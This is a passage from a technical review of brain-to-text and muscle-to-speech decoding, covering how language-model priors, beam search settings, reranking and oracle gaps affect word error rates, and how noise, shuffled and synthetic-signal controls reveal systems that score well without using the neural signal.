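Language models are not always most useful with the weakest signals. SimpleB2T improved on the language model alone by only 8 percentage points with one recording per word, but by 37 with five. Averaging several recordings cancels some of the noise, which leaves more evidence to combine with the language model's prior. A patient would have to attempt each word five times, but the network would not need to change. When Jayalath and Parker Jones stopped the system from giving extra weight to recordings that agreed, the error rose to 49.3%, so the agreement was also useful evidence that averaging alone would have discarded.

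The prompt is the cheapest of these settings to change, because it requires only a sentence of English. The researchers compared six prompts after finishing their main experiments, so they did not pick the main prompt by its test score. For each prompt they measured the language model alone and the combined system:

| What the prompt describes | Core: model alone | Core: combined | Expanded: model alone | Expanded: combined |
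|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "Sentence:" | 97.3% | 55.2% | 98.1% | 53.9% |
| A sentence from an English passage | 96.0% | 51.3% | 91.0% | 52.5% |
| Everyday speech | 91.8% | 51.8% | 90.0% | 49.8% |
| Speech in a clinical setting | 84.4% | 49.3% | 95.0% | 48.1% |
| A patient's short request to hospital staff | 73.8% | 36.6% | 91.8% | 44.8% |
| The same situation, with likely topics listed | 78.8% | 38.7% | 87.2% | 42.6% |

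In the first row, the language model with the generic prompt got 97.3% of the core words wrong by itself, which most people would call a complete failure. Adding it to the brain reader still cut the brain reader's error from 74.3% to 55.2%. Even without information about hospitals, a language model can rate "you can wash my" as likelier than "wash you my can".

The model's own score is also a poor guide to how much it will help. On the expanded sentences, the model alone scored 91.0% with the prompt about an English passage and 91.8% with the prompt about a patient's request. When it was combined with the signal reader, the scores were 52.5% and 44.8%. Some of that 7.7-point difference may be chance, because results varied by a few percentage points between training runs.

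Keeping only one partial sentence raises the error so much because each choice changes the prior for the next word. Suppose the sentence begins with "Can", but the evidence for the first word slightly favours "I". A decoder that keeps one candidate must continue from "I", and the language model then favours "would" or "do" when the next word is actually "you". One early mistake can therefore make the correct later words less likely to be chosen. A decoder with 50 candidates can keep both openings until later words show which is more likely. A vocabulary of 92 words allows about 6.6 billion five-word sentences, yet keeping just 25 candidates lowers the error to 37.9%, and keeping 500 instead of 50 barely helps.

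Maghsoudi and colleagues separated the effect of earlier mistakes from the value of context. When they gave the language model the true preceding words, accuracy kept rising as they increased the model's weight, until it had nearly all the weight. When the model used the words the system had decoded so far, too much weight on it lowered accuracy. They used the same model in both cases, so much of its usefulness depended on whether the preceding words were correct.

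These settings interact, so it is hard to work out a system's score from separate tests of its parts. But 50 development sentences were enough to find a good weight and a good treatment of agreement. A small trial of the whole system, with a few settings varied, can be more informative than a much larger test of the parts.

### Better words and worse letters

Brain2Qwerty v2, which Meta announced in June 2026, decodes brain activity recorded while people type rather than listen. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, used MEG to record nine people for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences altogether. Each volunteer heard a sentence, paused, and then typed it without seeing the text on a screen, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. The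 useful signals come mainly from the motor cortex, which controls finger movements. Unlike its predecessor, the system doesn't require the timing of each keystroke.

In *Text Without Typing*, an encoder, the signal reader, turns the brain recording into a string of characters. A second network groups the encoder's internal results by word and converts them into a form that a language model can use. Qwen3-4B, a language model fine-tuned for this task, then uses both the characters and the word-level results to write the sentence.

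The Decoder gives average error rates for three versions. The middle version uses a letter-sequence model, trained on large collections of text to estimate how likely letters are to follow one another.

| Version | Words wrong | Characters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder and letter-sequence model | 43% | 26% |
| Full system with fine-tuned language model | 39% | 31% |

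The language model lowered the word error rate but raised the character error rate. The earlier sentence "please bring me some water", which has 26 characters including spaces, shows how both can happen at once. If an encoder produces "pleese brimg me sone watar", four of the five words are wrong, for a word error rate of 80%, but only four characters are wrong, for a character error rate of 15%. If a language model then changes this to "please bring me the paper", only two words are wrong, so the word error rate halves to 40%. But turning "the paper" back into "some water" takes five character edits, so the character error rate rises to 19%.

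In this example, most people would prefer the misspelled version because their own prior lets them see that the patient wants water. The tidied version has a lower word error rate but would lead somebody to fetch a newspaper. Which output is better depends on who or what will read it next, and word error rate doesn't account for that further interpretation.

Something similar seems to happen in Brain2Qwerty v2. The encoder has a 28% character error rate. If those errors were spread evenly, it would get about 81% of five-letter words wrong. It actually got 55% of words wrong, so its errors must be bunched together in certain words, sentences or people. A language model can correct a word with only one or two wrong letters, but when most of the letters are wrong, it may write a fluent sentence with little connection to the original. For the participant with the worst results, the system turned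 "cars are not allowed on this road" into "had she not fallen down the stairs", getting only "not" right.

The letter-sequence model makes smaller, local corrections, which is why it improved both scores. The Decoder reports that the researchers prefer the full system because communication depends more on words and meaning than on exact characters. The full system's output was also closer in meaning to the target sentences. That choice is reasonable for average performance, but the average doesn't reflect how much harder it is for a reader to notice a fluent false sentence than a garbled word, which would matter to a patient.

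How much the language model helped also depended on what it received from the encoder. *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026), a paper on reading speech from facial muscles, describes a version of Brain2Qwerty v2 in which the language model received only the encoder's characters. That version improved on the encoder by about 6 percentage points, compared with 16 for the full system. The other 10 points came from also passing on the word-level results. Ringger and Allen's speech corrector had the same disadvantage, since it received only a finished transcript.

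Madishetty concludes that adding a language model to a weak encoder gains less than 10 percentage points. That fits the version that saw only characters, but not the full system, and certainly not SimpleB2T. His broader point, that the final result depends largely on the quality of the encoder, is more convincing. A language model can make good use of weak evidence, but it can't supply information missing from the recording. Zhang's team also found that the encoder mattered most, and more training data improved it. According to *Text Without Typing*, its character error rate fell from about 50% with 20 hours of training recordings to about 25% with 90.

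### How far the results reach

SimpleB2T's main result comes from one listener. The published margin of 1.7 percentage points around the 36.6% score describes variation between five training runs, not between people. Results varied considerably among the nine people in Brain2Qwerty v2, where the best participant had a word error rate of 22% and the average was 39%.

SimpleB2T identifies words that a person heard, and Brain2Qwerty v2 relies on real finger movements by healthy volunteers, so neither system reads private thoughts. Maghsoudi and colleagues tested imagined speech, but with only two poems, known word boundaries and a vocabulary limited to the words in those poems. They tested the system on new people but not on new texts.

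The task also makes decoding much easier for SimpleB2T. It is given the start time of every word and the number of words in each sentence, and it chooses from only 92 words. Jayalath and Parker Jones estimate that it conveys only about 8.5% of the information per word in a standard collection of telephone conversations, largely because most of what people say lies outside its vocabulary. They compare their result with a 2021 study in which a person with paralysis used a surgical implant to produce sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, with a median word error rate of 25.6%. But that person was trying to speak, which is closer to what a patient would need to do.

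The test sentences may suit the language model unusually well. Jayalath and Parker Jones wrote them with help from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and then checked them for plausibility. Sentences written with one language model's help are probably easier for another to predict than what patients really say. The sentences have not been clinically validated, and sentences collected from patients could give a weaker result with the same brain reader.

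The researchers did test whether later words were another source of help. Each three-second recording usually includes the brain's response to the next few words of the original story, which might give away the target word. They compared recordings in which those later words were good clues with recordings in which they were poor ones, using the same target words in both groups. The combined system was right 64.9% of the time with good clues and 65.3% with poor ones, so it doesn't seem to have benefited from them.

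Differences between tasks make it risky to compare the size of the gains. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field, that researchers should interpret scores within the conditions of each experiment and not pool them. In SimpleB2T, the language model removed 26% of the brain reader's word errors with the generic prompt and about 51%, roughly double, with a prompt that described the situation in one sentence. In Brain2Qwerty v2, which has no fixed list of words, the language model removed about 29% of the encoder's word errors. The two systems differ in too many ways for the closeness of 26% and 29% to mean much.

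## How search and decoder settings change the score of an unchanged model

Changing a decoder's settings can shift the word error rate by tens of percentage points, even when the model that reads the signal for it is unchanged.

### From probabilities to a sentence

The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most likely option at each step and never revises that choice. Beam search, the method SimpleB2T uses, extends several partial sentences at once and keeps only the best few at each step. The number it keeps is called the beam width.

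Suppose someone says "feed the cat" and the decoder has a beam width of two. The scores below are made up and already combine the evidence for each word with the prior.

| Step | Best candidates and their scores | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| First word | feet 0.50, feed 0.40, fee 0.10 | feet, feed |
| Second word | feed the 0.24, feet the 0.10, feed a 0.08 | feed the, feet the |
| Third word | feed the cap 0.120, feed the cat 0.096, feet the cap 0.035 | feed the cap, feed the cat |

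The two sentences left at the end are the candidate list. The decoder picks the one with the higher score, "feed the cap", which gives a WER of 33%. Reranking means scoring the finished candidates again, often with a language model that is too slow to use at every step. A good reranker would probably put "feed the cat" first. The oracle score is the WER from always choosing the candidate with the fewest errors. Here it is 0%. Calculating it requires the correct answer, so it measures the best result available in the list and not what a user would get.

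Jayalath and Parker Jones found that a beam width of one removed most of SimpleB2T's gain. At that width, the decoder would output "feet the cap", a word error rate of 67%. Reranking could not help, because the list would contain no other candidates.

*LightBeam* (Feghhi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-size decoder for brain implants that keeps up to 1,000 candidates. The decoder extends each one with every possible speech sound and drops any that could not be part of a word in its dictionary. When a candidate completes a word, a small language model scores it. About once a second, a larger language model rescores all the remaining candidates.

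When Feghhi and colleagues used the larger model only at the end of each sentence, WER on their validation sentences rose from 14.2% to 17.2% for one patient and from 6.4% to 8.3% for another. The search had probably already discarded sentences that the larger model would have rated highly, and reranking can't recover them.

### Three scores for reading facial muscles

Myovox, the system that reads speech from facial muscles, shows how much decoder settings can affect a score. Madishetty built it on recordings from 31 sensors on the face and neck of one healthy person speaking aloud. The recordings came from *emg2speech* (Gowda, Comstock and Miller, 2025), which also described an earlier system and reported a word error rate (WER) of 51.17%. The code released with that paper did not reproduce the figure. Madishetty measured a WER of about 75% with the released settings and 40.63% with corrected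 settings.

The most important correction was to lower the score of the "blank", an output that means no new sound should be written down. Fifty times a second, the network gives a probability to the blank and to each speech sound. The blank usually gets most of the probability, so a decoder that uses these numbers unadjusted leaves out many real sounds. The correction subtracts a constant, the blank penalty, from the blank's logarithmic score. A penalty of 2 divides the blank's probability by about 7.4. If the blank had 92% and "t" had 8%, the odds against "t" would fall from 11.5:1 to about 1.6:1, and the dictionary and language model could then easily raise the score of "t" above that of the blank.

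Raising the blank penalty from 0, its value in the release, to 2 lowered the WER on 200 validation sentences from 77.6% to 60.6%. Madishetty changed only this number in the decoder and nothing in the network, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the study. The penalty is also an ordinary setting to tune. Feghhi and colleagues list a similar value, the logarithm of 7 (about 1.95), for the standard decoder on one of their two sets of recordings.

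Part of the improvement from 75% to 40.63% came from the network itself, because Madishetty also chose a different snapshot from its training run. The change lowered the phone error rate, which is calculated like WER but over speech sounds instead of words, from 42.9% to 39.0%. Madishetty measured this rate with greedy decoding and no dictionary or language model, so later decoder settings can't explain the drop.

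Gowda and colleagues' published result had a phone error rate of 38.19%, and Madishetty's reproduction had 39.02%. If the two networks were about equally good at recognising sounds, the 10.5-point difference in WER must have come from later steps. Madishetty concludes that all of it came from the decoder.

That is good evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because two networks with the same error rate can make mistakes that are not equally easy to correct, as with the two five-letter devices. The test sentences also differed, but this can't plausibly explain the gap in WER. Madishetty used 400 sentences from one speaker, while Gowda and colleagues' figures cover those and 60 more from a second speaker, who has the paralysing disease ALS. If every sentence counted equally, the WER on the extra 60 would have to be about 121% to raise the average from 40.63% to 51.17%.

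A more serious problem is that the two phone error rates may not measure the same thing. Gowda and colleagues report 38.19% for their full decoding procedure, which included a dictionary and a language model. They also report 32.78% for a network trained only on speech sounds, with greedy decoding and only the first speaker. If a network like that one produced the 51.17% result, the original component was better than Madishetty's, and the published decoder failed to use even more of its evidence than the comparison suggests.

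Replacing a decoder makes much less difference when the old one was already well tuned. Feghhi and colleagues kept the same signal readers and replaced the standard decoder on two public benchmarks. Word error rate fell from 9.71% to 9.37% on one and from 6.72% to 6.47% on the other. Yang and colleagues note that the new decoder also used different language resources, so better search may not account for all of even these small gains. The new decoder's larger advantage was that it needed about 10 GB of memory instead of about 320 GB, so someone could get the same performance with a much cheaper computer.

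### Was the component the limit?

Madishetty later improved nearly every part of Myovox. The original network could use only past signals, and replacing it with one that uses signals from the whole sentence lowered the WER from 40.63% to 26.14%. Averaging its output with a second network's lowered the WER to 23.47%. Madishetty then ran the decoder with several weights on the muscle evidence and pooled the candidate lists, and the top candidate from the pool had a WER of 23.26%. Finally, a fine-tuned language model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced the final sentence from the candidates and the detected speech sounds, which lowered the WER to 18.53%.

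Pooling the lists lowered the oracle score to 9.30%, from 11.94% for the best single list, so much better sentences were available. The decoder's own first choice hardly improved, so scoring only that choice would have made pooling look nearly useless.

Madishetty argues that reranking is "exhausted" at 18.5% and that the limit is now the network's phone error rate of about 21%. On this view, reranking cannot close the remaining nine-point gap from 18.53% to 9.30% because the correct words never appeared among the candidates.

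This conflicts with the definition of the oracle score. If a correct word is missing from every candidate, even perfect selection gets it wrong, so missing words are already counted in the 9.30%. The other 9.23 points, about half of the remaining error, arose because the system did not choose the best sentences in the pool. Madishetty also says that getting below roughly 10% requires a better network, but perfect selection from the existing pool would reach 9.30%.

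Perfect selection may be impossible. If the muscle signals fit "cat" and "cap" equally well and both make sense in the sentence, no reranker can reliably choose between them. A better network could, so Madishetty may still be right that the next year of work should go into the network. Switching to a network that reads whole sentences cut the error rate by 14.5 percentage points, while all later changes cut it by 7.6. But even if a better network would probably help more, that doesn't show that better selection can't help. Trying stronger rerankers on the same pool would test this more directly.

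Phone error was not a reliable guide to Myovox's progress either. Training the network to imitate features of the speaker's recorded voice lowered phone error from 23.71% to 22.34%, but WER barely changed, from 26.10% to 26.14%. Averaging two networks lowered phone error by a similar amount, 1.4 points, and lowered WER by 2.7 points. Madishetty suggests that averaging also changed the probabilities of sounds that were not ranked first, which greedy decoding ignores but beam search uses.

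### Choosing between sentences from brain implants

Two 2026 studies of brain implants measured selection more directly. Both used recordings from people with ALS who were trying to speak. Olak, Boccato and Ferrante (2026), in *Decoding the decoder*, generated up to 148 candidates for each sentence, 20 by beam search and 128 by random sampling from the network's probabilities. They then compared several ways of choosing one:

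| How the system chose the sentence | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no candidate list | 25.6% |
| Top result of beam search | 24.8% |
| Language model's score only | 27.2% |
| Closeness to the predicted speech sounds only | 23.2% |
| Probability of the sentence's sounds given the brain signal only | 22.6% |
| All three scores combined | 19.4% |
| Oracle | 14.5% |

The network's phone error rate was 14.3% throughout. The language model did worse by itself than greedy decoding because it picked the most plausible English candidate, regardless of what the patient had tried to say. It still helped when combined with the other two scores, which kept the choice close to the brain signal. The best single score lowered the error rate by 3 points compared with greedy decoding, and all three together lowered it by 6.2. The improvement increased the time needed to decode the 880 test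 sentences from 46 seconds to 282.

The other study started from a much better system. Cinà (2026), in *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring*, took lists of 100 candidates from a published decoder and changed only the reranker. The correct sentence was on the list 89% of the time, but the decoder put it first only 68% of the time. Its first choices had a WER of 8.09%, while the oracle score was 2.5%. (The oracle score covers 1,397 sentences and the WER covers 978 of them, so the difference between the two is approximate.)

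Cinà used the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways. In the first, the model calculated how probable each candidate was as English, and the system combined this with the decoder's score. WER fell to 7.75%, which could have been chance. After Cinà retuned the weight on the brain evidence, it fell to 7.42%, which was statistically significant. In the second, Cinà gave the model a lettered list of all the candidates and asked for the letter of the most natural sentence. WER was 8.11%, no better than without the model. When the model chose something other than the decoder's top-scoring candidate, it was right only 2.4% of the time.

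Cinà tested just one wording of the lettered list, so that wording may have caused part of the failure. The best result, 6.93%, came from Jev, a commercial model trained specifically to choose from fixed options. Jev is closed, but the contrast between the two uses of Qwen2.5-7B doesn't depend on it. The study also has only one author and one patient.

### Reading the oracle gap

The difference between the system's first choice and the oracle score is called the oracle gap. It is the most that better selection from the same list could add. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives a simple formula for how much of it a method achieves:

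share of gap closed = (WER of first choice − WER after selection) / (WER of first choice − oracle WER)

For Myovox this is (23.26 − 18.53) / (23.26 − 9.30), or 34%. The table below compares that figure with those for the two implant studies and for an ordinary speech recogniser tested in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (Novosad, 2026). For Olak and colleagues' system, the first choice is the result of greedy decoding.

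| Signal and candidate list | First choice | Best selection | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain implant, up to 148 candidates | 25.6% | 19.4% | 14.5% | 56% |
| Facial muscles, pooled lists | 23.26% | 18.53% | 9.30% | 34% |
| Brain implant, 100 candidates | 8.09% | 6.93% | 2.5% | about 21% |
| Ordinary speech, 128 candidates | 6.02% | 5.53% | 3.53% | 20% |

In three of the four systems, the best available method closed about a third of the gap or less, so the oracle score should not be treated as a forecast. The share closed could still change, because it depends heavily on the method. Novosad tried eleven ways of choosing with information from the recogniser, and none gave a significant improvement. Choosing by a language model's score alone raised the WER to 9.75%. The method that worked used the language model to weight all the candidates and then picked the sentence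 closest, on average, to the rest.

A selection method can also work on one task and fail on another. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) describes a system that produced 17 candidates for each of several speech tasks. In transcription, always choosing the best candidate would have lowered the word error rate by 32.1 points, and choosing the one the model rated most likely lowered it by 24.9. The same rule made the system's spoken question answering and summaries much worse.

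The gap also depends on the candidate list. With the same recogniser, Novosad's oracle score fell from 4.44% with 16 candidates to 3.53% with 128. The best selection method improved much less, from 5.79% to 5.53%, because a longer list also contains more wrong answers to reject. A list of every possible sentence would have an oracle score of 0% but would contain no information about the recording. Evaluators who report an oracle score therefore need to report the number of candidates and how the system produced them. It would also help to calculate the oracle score for an equally long list made without the signal, for the same reason that a system's score needs a prior-only baseline.

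The oracle score limits only methods that choose from the candidate list. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* points out that a language model that rewrites the candidates can produce a correct word that none of them contained. Such a model can therefore do better than the oracle, but it can also replace correct words with wrong ones.

When a test of dangerous capabilities shows a large oracle gap, a low score may reflect poor selection. The model is already producing better answers than the ones being scored, and someone with a better way to choose could get them without improving the model. If the gap is small, better selection is unlikely to change the result. In one of Novosad's tests, on recordings of parliamentary speeches, the recogniser's first choice was the best candidate 91.5% of the time, so only new candidates or a better recogniser could have helped much.

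A large gap between the first-choice score and the oracle score matters more if the expected user could recognise a good answer. Users who can run a program to see whether it works may get close to the oracle score. They may do little better than the first choice when the answer is a plan and they can't tell a sound one from one that is only plausible. The same comparison applies to AI agents that attempt a task several times, since their attempts also form a candidate list.

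## When the combination fails or only appears to work

Adding a language model can halve the errors of a weak signal reader, but sometimes it helps much less. Some combined systems score well without using the signal at all.

### Errors that a prior cannot repair

Zweig and Nedel (2007), in *Empirical Properties of Multilingual Phone-to-Word Transduction*, measured how much a given amount of error in one component, the recognition of phones (speech sounds), reduces the accuracy of the final words. They wrote out sentences from telephone conversations in Egyptian Arabic, Mandarin, English, German and Spanish as correct strings of phones. They then corrupted the strings by known amounts, imitating the mistakes a real recogniser made in each language. A noisy-channel decoder tried to recover the words using a pronunciation dictionary, a language model and a table of how often each phone is replaced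 by each of the others.

In all five languages, word error rose almost linearly with phone error. Each extra percentage point of phone error added about 1.4 percentage points of word error, and even small amounts of phone error did harm. The real recogniser got 56.4% of English phones wrong. At that level, the linear trend gives a word error rate of about 81%, so this prior would not have made up for the recogniser's errors.

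One example shows why even rare errors do some harm. The sentence is "I'm sorry we'll blame him", and the corruption turns the "l" and "b" between "we'll" and "blame" into one wrong sound. The decoder restored "blame" but produced "I'm sorry we blame him", which is equally good English. A prior can correct an error that leads to nonsense, but it is little help when the error leads to another sensible sentence. Some errors will always be of the second kind, so word errors become rarer as phone errors do, but there is no threshold of phone errors below which they vanish.

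The slope of 1.4 suggests that the prior was repairing about half of the damage. Zweig and Nedel describe the slope as 1.4 word errors for every phone error and see no evidence of redundancy in the results. That reads too much into the number, because the two rates have different denominators. In the example sentence, two errors in 16 phones give a phone error rate of 12.5%, while only one error in five words gives a word error rate of 20%. With about three phones to a word, a decoder that repaired nothing would add roughly three points of word error for each point of phone error, at least while errors were rare, which is about twice the observed slope.

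Some words came out wrong even when every phone was right, because some words sound alike and some strings of phones can be divided into words in more than one way. With perfect phones, the error rate was 0.6% for Arabic, 2.3% for English, 5.0% for Spanish and 8.9% for Mandarin, where errors were counted in characters. Mandarin had the highest rate because the phone set ignored tone, which distinguishes many Mandarin words. A component can therefore get a perfect score on its own test and still omit something the rest of the system needs.

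It is less clear how much of this would hold for a modern system. The training transcripts contained only about 150,000 words per language, while current language models learn from trillions. Zweig and Nedel caution that their results are specific to their training text, dictionaries, conversational speech and decoder. Lee and Chen showed with four language models how much the training text can matter.

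Zweig and Nedel also passed only the single best phone string to the decoder. The decoder had data on how often "b" turned into "p" on average, but not on whether another phone had scored almost as well as a particular "b". By contrast, the facial-muscle system Myovox gave its later stages probabilities and lists of candidates, and it reached a word error rate of 18.53% with about 21% of phones wrong. At that phone error rate, Zweig and Nedel's line for English would give a word error rate of about 32%. The speech and the sentences differed too, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the extra evidence and a better prior help.

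### From phone errors to word errors

*iPhoneme* (Cha, Chun and Park, 2026) provides a simple calculation of how errors accumulate. The study used recordings from a brain implant in one person who was trying to speak, and its system got 7.86% of phones (speech sounds) wrong. If errors occur independently, the probability that a word of average length, 4.5 phones, contains no errors is (1 − 0.0786)⁴·⁵, or about 69%. The system actually got 73.4% of words right.

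Cha and colleagues attribute the difference to their search procedure, which they think corrected related errors within words. That may be so, but uneven errors would have the same effect without any correction. If half of the sentences had no phone errors and the other half had an error rate of 15.7%, the overall rate would still be 7.86%, and about 73% of words would be intact. Their errors were uneven, with nearly perfect accuracy on sessions from 2023 and about 81% on those from 2025, which contained harder words and came after a seven-month gap in recording. A mixture of short and long words also raises the share of intact words a little.

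So the prior may have corrected very few errors in the step from phones to words. Results from the same patient suggest that it could have corrected far more. Yang and colleagues list an earlier clinical trial in which a speech decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary got 2.5% of this patient's words wrong over its final five test sessions. Cha and colleagues report a phone accuracy of 89% for that trial and 92% for their own system, yet their system's word error rate was about ten times as high.

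The sessions were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but harder sentences seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. It more probably comes from how each system used its phones. Cha and colleagues' search used a language model of phone sequences, which favours strings of sounds that are common in English but doesn't require them to form words. The search discarded the close alternatives before a general-purpose language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, turned the finished string into a sentence.

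Cha and colleagues also found that a badly built prior can be worse than none. An early version of their phone model gave every possible next phone the same probability, 1 in 42, after any sequence missing from its training data. Phone accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 89.4% with no language model. When they changed the model to fall back on shorter sequences from the training data instead, much as Jelinek's group had done with words in the 1970s, accuracy rose to 90.0%.

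### A good score without any brain signal

False success is harder to notice because the score looks normal. Jayalath and Parker Jones found a case in an influential method, published by d'Ascoli and colleagues in 2025, that uses brain responses to identify the words a person hears. The method had improved accuracy by about 50% on average by decoding all the words of a sentence together rather than one at a time. The natural assumption was that the network used connections between the brain's responses to successive words.

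Jayalath and Parker Jones describe a simpler route to the answer:

1. The method cuts out three seconds of signal from the moment each word begins. The researchers supply these starting times.
2. Most words are much shorter than three seconds, so neighbouring pieces overlap. In the natural speech they studied, neighbours shared 90.6% of their signal on average.
3. The network receives all the pieces together. If a spike appears 1.0 seconds into one piece and 0.7 seconds into the next, the second word must have begun 0.3 seconds after the first.
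4. This interval is a good guide to how long the first word lasted. The correlation between the two was 0.90.
5. Words differ in their usual length, so the network can discard many candidates. A very short word is more likely to be "the" than "window".

The network can do all of this without learning anything about how a brain responds to language. To test whether it did, Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the recordings with a synthetic signal of random, smoothed pulses unrelated to the words. They cut this signal at the words' true starting times, so the pieces overlapped just as before. They trained and tested the network on the fifty most frequent words, counting each word equally, so guessing would score 2%.

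| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real recordings, words read together | 22.3% |
| Synthetic signal, overlapping pieces | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| Real recordings, one word at a time | 9.5% |
| Synthetic signal, no overlap | 5.8% |

The synthetic signal did almost as well as the brain signal. When each piece came from its own synthetic signal, accuracy fell to 5.8%, so most of the score came from the overlap. That is still better than guessing, probably because the network could use each word's position in the sentence.

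Jayalath and Parker Jones got the same result with recordings from 32 other listeners and with two other datasets. In the original study, reading words together had helped in all but two of the nine datasets. Those two came from reading experiments that showed every word for the same length of time, which makes the shortcut useless.

*Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026) reports a second test of the same problem, with two decoders. The researchers shifted the starting times by random amounts of up to two seconds, and accuracy fell markedly for both real recordings and noise. Noise contains no brain response to the word, so only the loss of timing can explain that fall. The fall with real recordings proves little by itself, because a misplaced piece may also miss the brain's response.

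This kind of control can also support a method's results. Jayalath and Parker Jones applied it to the first version of Brain2Qwerty, which decodes what people type and also uses aligned pieces of signal. The system got 34.9% of characters correct with real recordings and 6.8% with synthetic ones, compared with 3.45% for guessing. Timing may help the system slightly, but it cannot account for most of its score.

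The shortcut was a poor basis for a larger system. In SimpleB2T's core patient sentences, the words come from separate recordings, so the pieces don't overlap. With five recordings per word and a language model, d'Ascoli and colleagues' network got 79.4% of words wrong. The language model alone got 73.8% wrong, so adding the network made the result worse. On the expanded sentences, adding the network helped, but it only reduced the error rate from 91.8% to 85.5%.

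The network's error on the core sentences barely changed when it was retrained without overlap, staying at 79.2%, so unfamiliarity with separate pieces was not the main problem. SimpleB2T, which reads words one at a time, had an error of 36.6% with the same language model. On single words in natural speech, however, the network scored 22.3% and SimpleB2T 9.5%, so an evaluator relying on those scores would have picked the approach that did worse on sentences.

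### What each control rules out

To test whether SimpleB2T was getting its score in a similar way, Jayalath and Parker Jones compared it with three versions that lacked the true brain evidence. All used the same language model, prompt and sentence lengths.

The prior-only control had a 73.8% error, so the language model could not have produced the 36.6% result by itself. This control is the most direct check on a fluent system and usually the one that takes the fewest resources.

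For the noise control, the researchers replaced each recording with random numbers that had the same average and spread as real recordings at every sensor and moment. The error rose to 97.1%, much higher than it would have been if the system had learned to produce likely patient sentences whatever its input. But Yang and colleagues point out that noise may be unlike anything in a network's training data, so failing on it is weak evidence that the network normally reads language from the brain. The network may just be responding badly to unfamiliar input.

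The shuffled control avoids most of that problem. Jayalath and Parker Jones ran the network on real recordings and then randomly reassigned its outputs among the test words. The outputs were just as realistic but belonged to the wrong words, and the error was 88.3%. General features of the outputs, such as a tendency to favour common words, therefore cannot explain the system's 36.6% error. The system needed evidence from each word's own recording.

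The decoder did worse with noise or shuffling than the language model did alone. It still gave the brain reader's scores their usual weight, so useless evidence pulled it away from sentences that the language model would have got partly right. The strength of the prior therefore has to be measured with the prior-only control, because a bad score with noise doesn't show that the prior is weak.

None of these three controls would have exposed the duration shortcut. The language model had no information about word durations. Drawing fresh noise for every word would have destroyed the overlap between pieces, and shuffling the outputs would have attached each duration to the wrong word. The older method would have done badly on both of these tests, and so would have appeared to depend on brain activity. The synthetic signal exposed the shortcut because it removed the brain activity but kept the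 timing. A control needs to remove the evidence that is supposed to explain the score but keep the suspected shortcut.

SimpleB2T may still get some help from timing. Its accuracy was higher for words with more consistent durations, though the correlation was modest (0.26 in magnitude). The network could perhaps detect when a word ended from the brain's response to the next one. That information would at least come from the brain, but it might be missing when a patient attempts one word at a time.

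### The earlier warning from EEG

*Brain-to-text*, a 2015 paper on decoding spoken phrases from electrodes on the surface of the brain, had already tested how well the language model and dictionary performed without neural information. The researchers shifted the training signals by half their length and left the labels in place. The signals still looked like brain activity, and the prior was unchanged, but the signals no longer matched the words.

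Much of the later work on electroencephalography (EEG), which records from electrodes on the scalp, lacked such a check. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) re-examined a well-known design that gave a pretrained language model EEG from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They trained some versions on EEG and others on random numbers, then tested each version on both.

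The results were nearly the same whether the system was trained and tested on EEG or on random numbers. With the language model BART, the EEG version scored 39.3% on BLEU-1, roughly the share of its words that also appear in the correct sentence, and the random-number version scored 39.7%. Their word error rates were 78.08% and 78.09%.

Even these scores depended on teacher forcing, in which the test supplied the correct word after each prediction, before the model predicted the next one. A model that had written "feet" for "feed" would continue from "feed", so its mistakes never accumulated. Teacher forcing is a normal training method, but a patient's device cannot use it, because nobody knows the correct words in advance. Without teacher forcing, BART's BLEU-1 score was 13.7% with EEG and 14.2% with random numbers.

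The model's sentences were still often fluent. When a person had read a lukewarm film review, the EEG version wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The random-number version wrote about somebody's degree from the University of Virginia. Many outputs began with "He was", regardless of what the person had read. The models had learned what sentences in the training text looked like, and Jo and colleagues suspected they had learned little else.

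The study shows that the published scores could not count as evidence of reading the brain, but it does not show that EEG contains no language. Without teacher forcing, one of the three language models, T5, scored about one point higher when trained and tested on EEG than on random numbers. A difference that small could easily be chance, but a better network might find more.

### How testing has changed

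Comparisons with noise are now more common. *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025), published in *Scientific Reports*, used this approach. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the same reading data and found no statistically significant difference between results from EEG and from noise, with or without teacher forcing.

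Zhang and colleagues also collected new recordings of people reading sentences and silently recalling them, with the same sentences repeated over several days. This time they measured how closely each model's output correlated with a numerical representation of the right sentence, rather than asking the model to write text. The correlations were between 0.09 and 0.17 when the models received EEG and between 0.01 and 0.07 when they received noise. This is more encouraging, but recognising something about a repeated sentence is much easier than writing out a new one.

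For all eight models, the noise scores listed for the new recordings also match those for the old reading data to two decimal places. That would be very unlikely if the researchers had run the noise test separately on each dataset. They may have reused the old results, in which case the new recordings still lack their own noise control.

Researchers have also begun to use measures that a system cannot pass by guessing fluently. Yang and colleagues describe a test of whether a generated sentence can be matched to the correct one among 24 candidates. An older EEG model had the highest word overlap of the three systems compared, 11.9%, but its sentences were matched correctly only 4.17% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. A newer system had a lower overlap, 9.0%, but a matching rate of 16.2%. Ranking the systems by overlap would have favoured the older model, even though its output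 carried no detectable information about the sentence.

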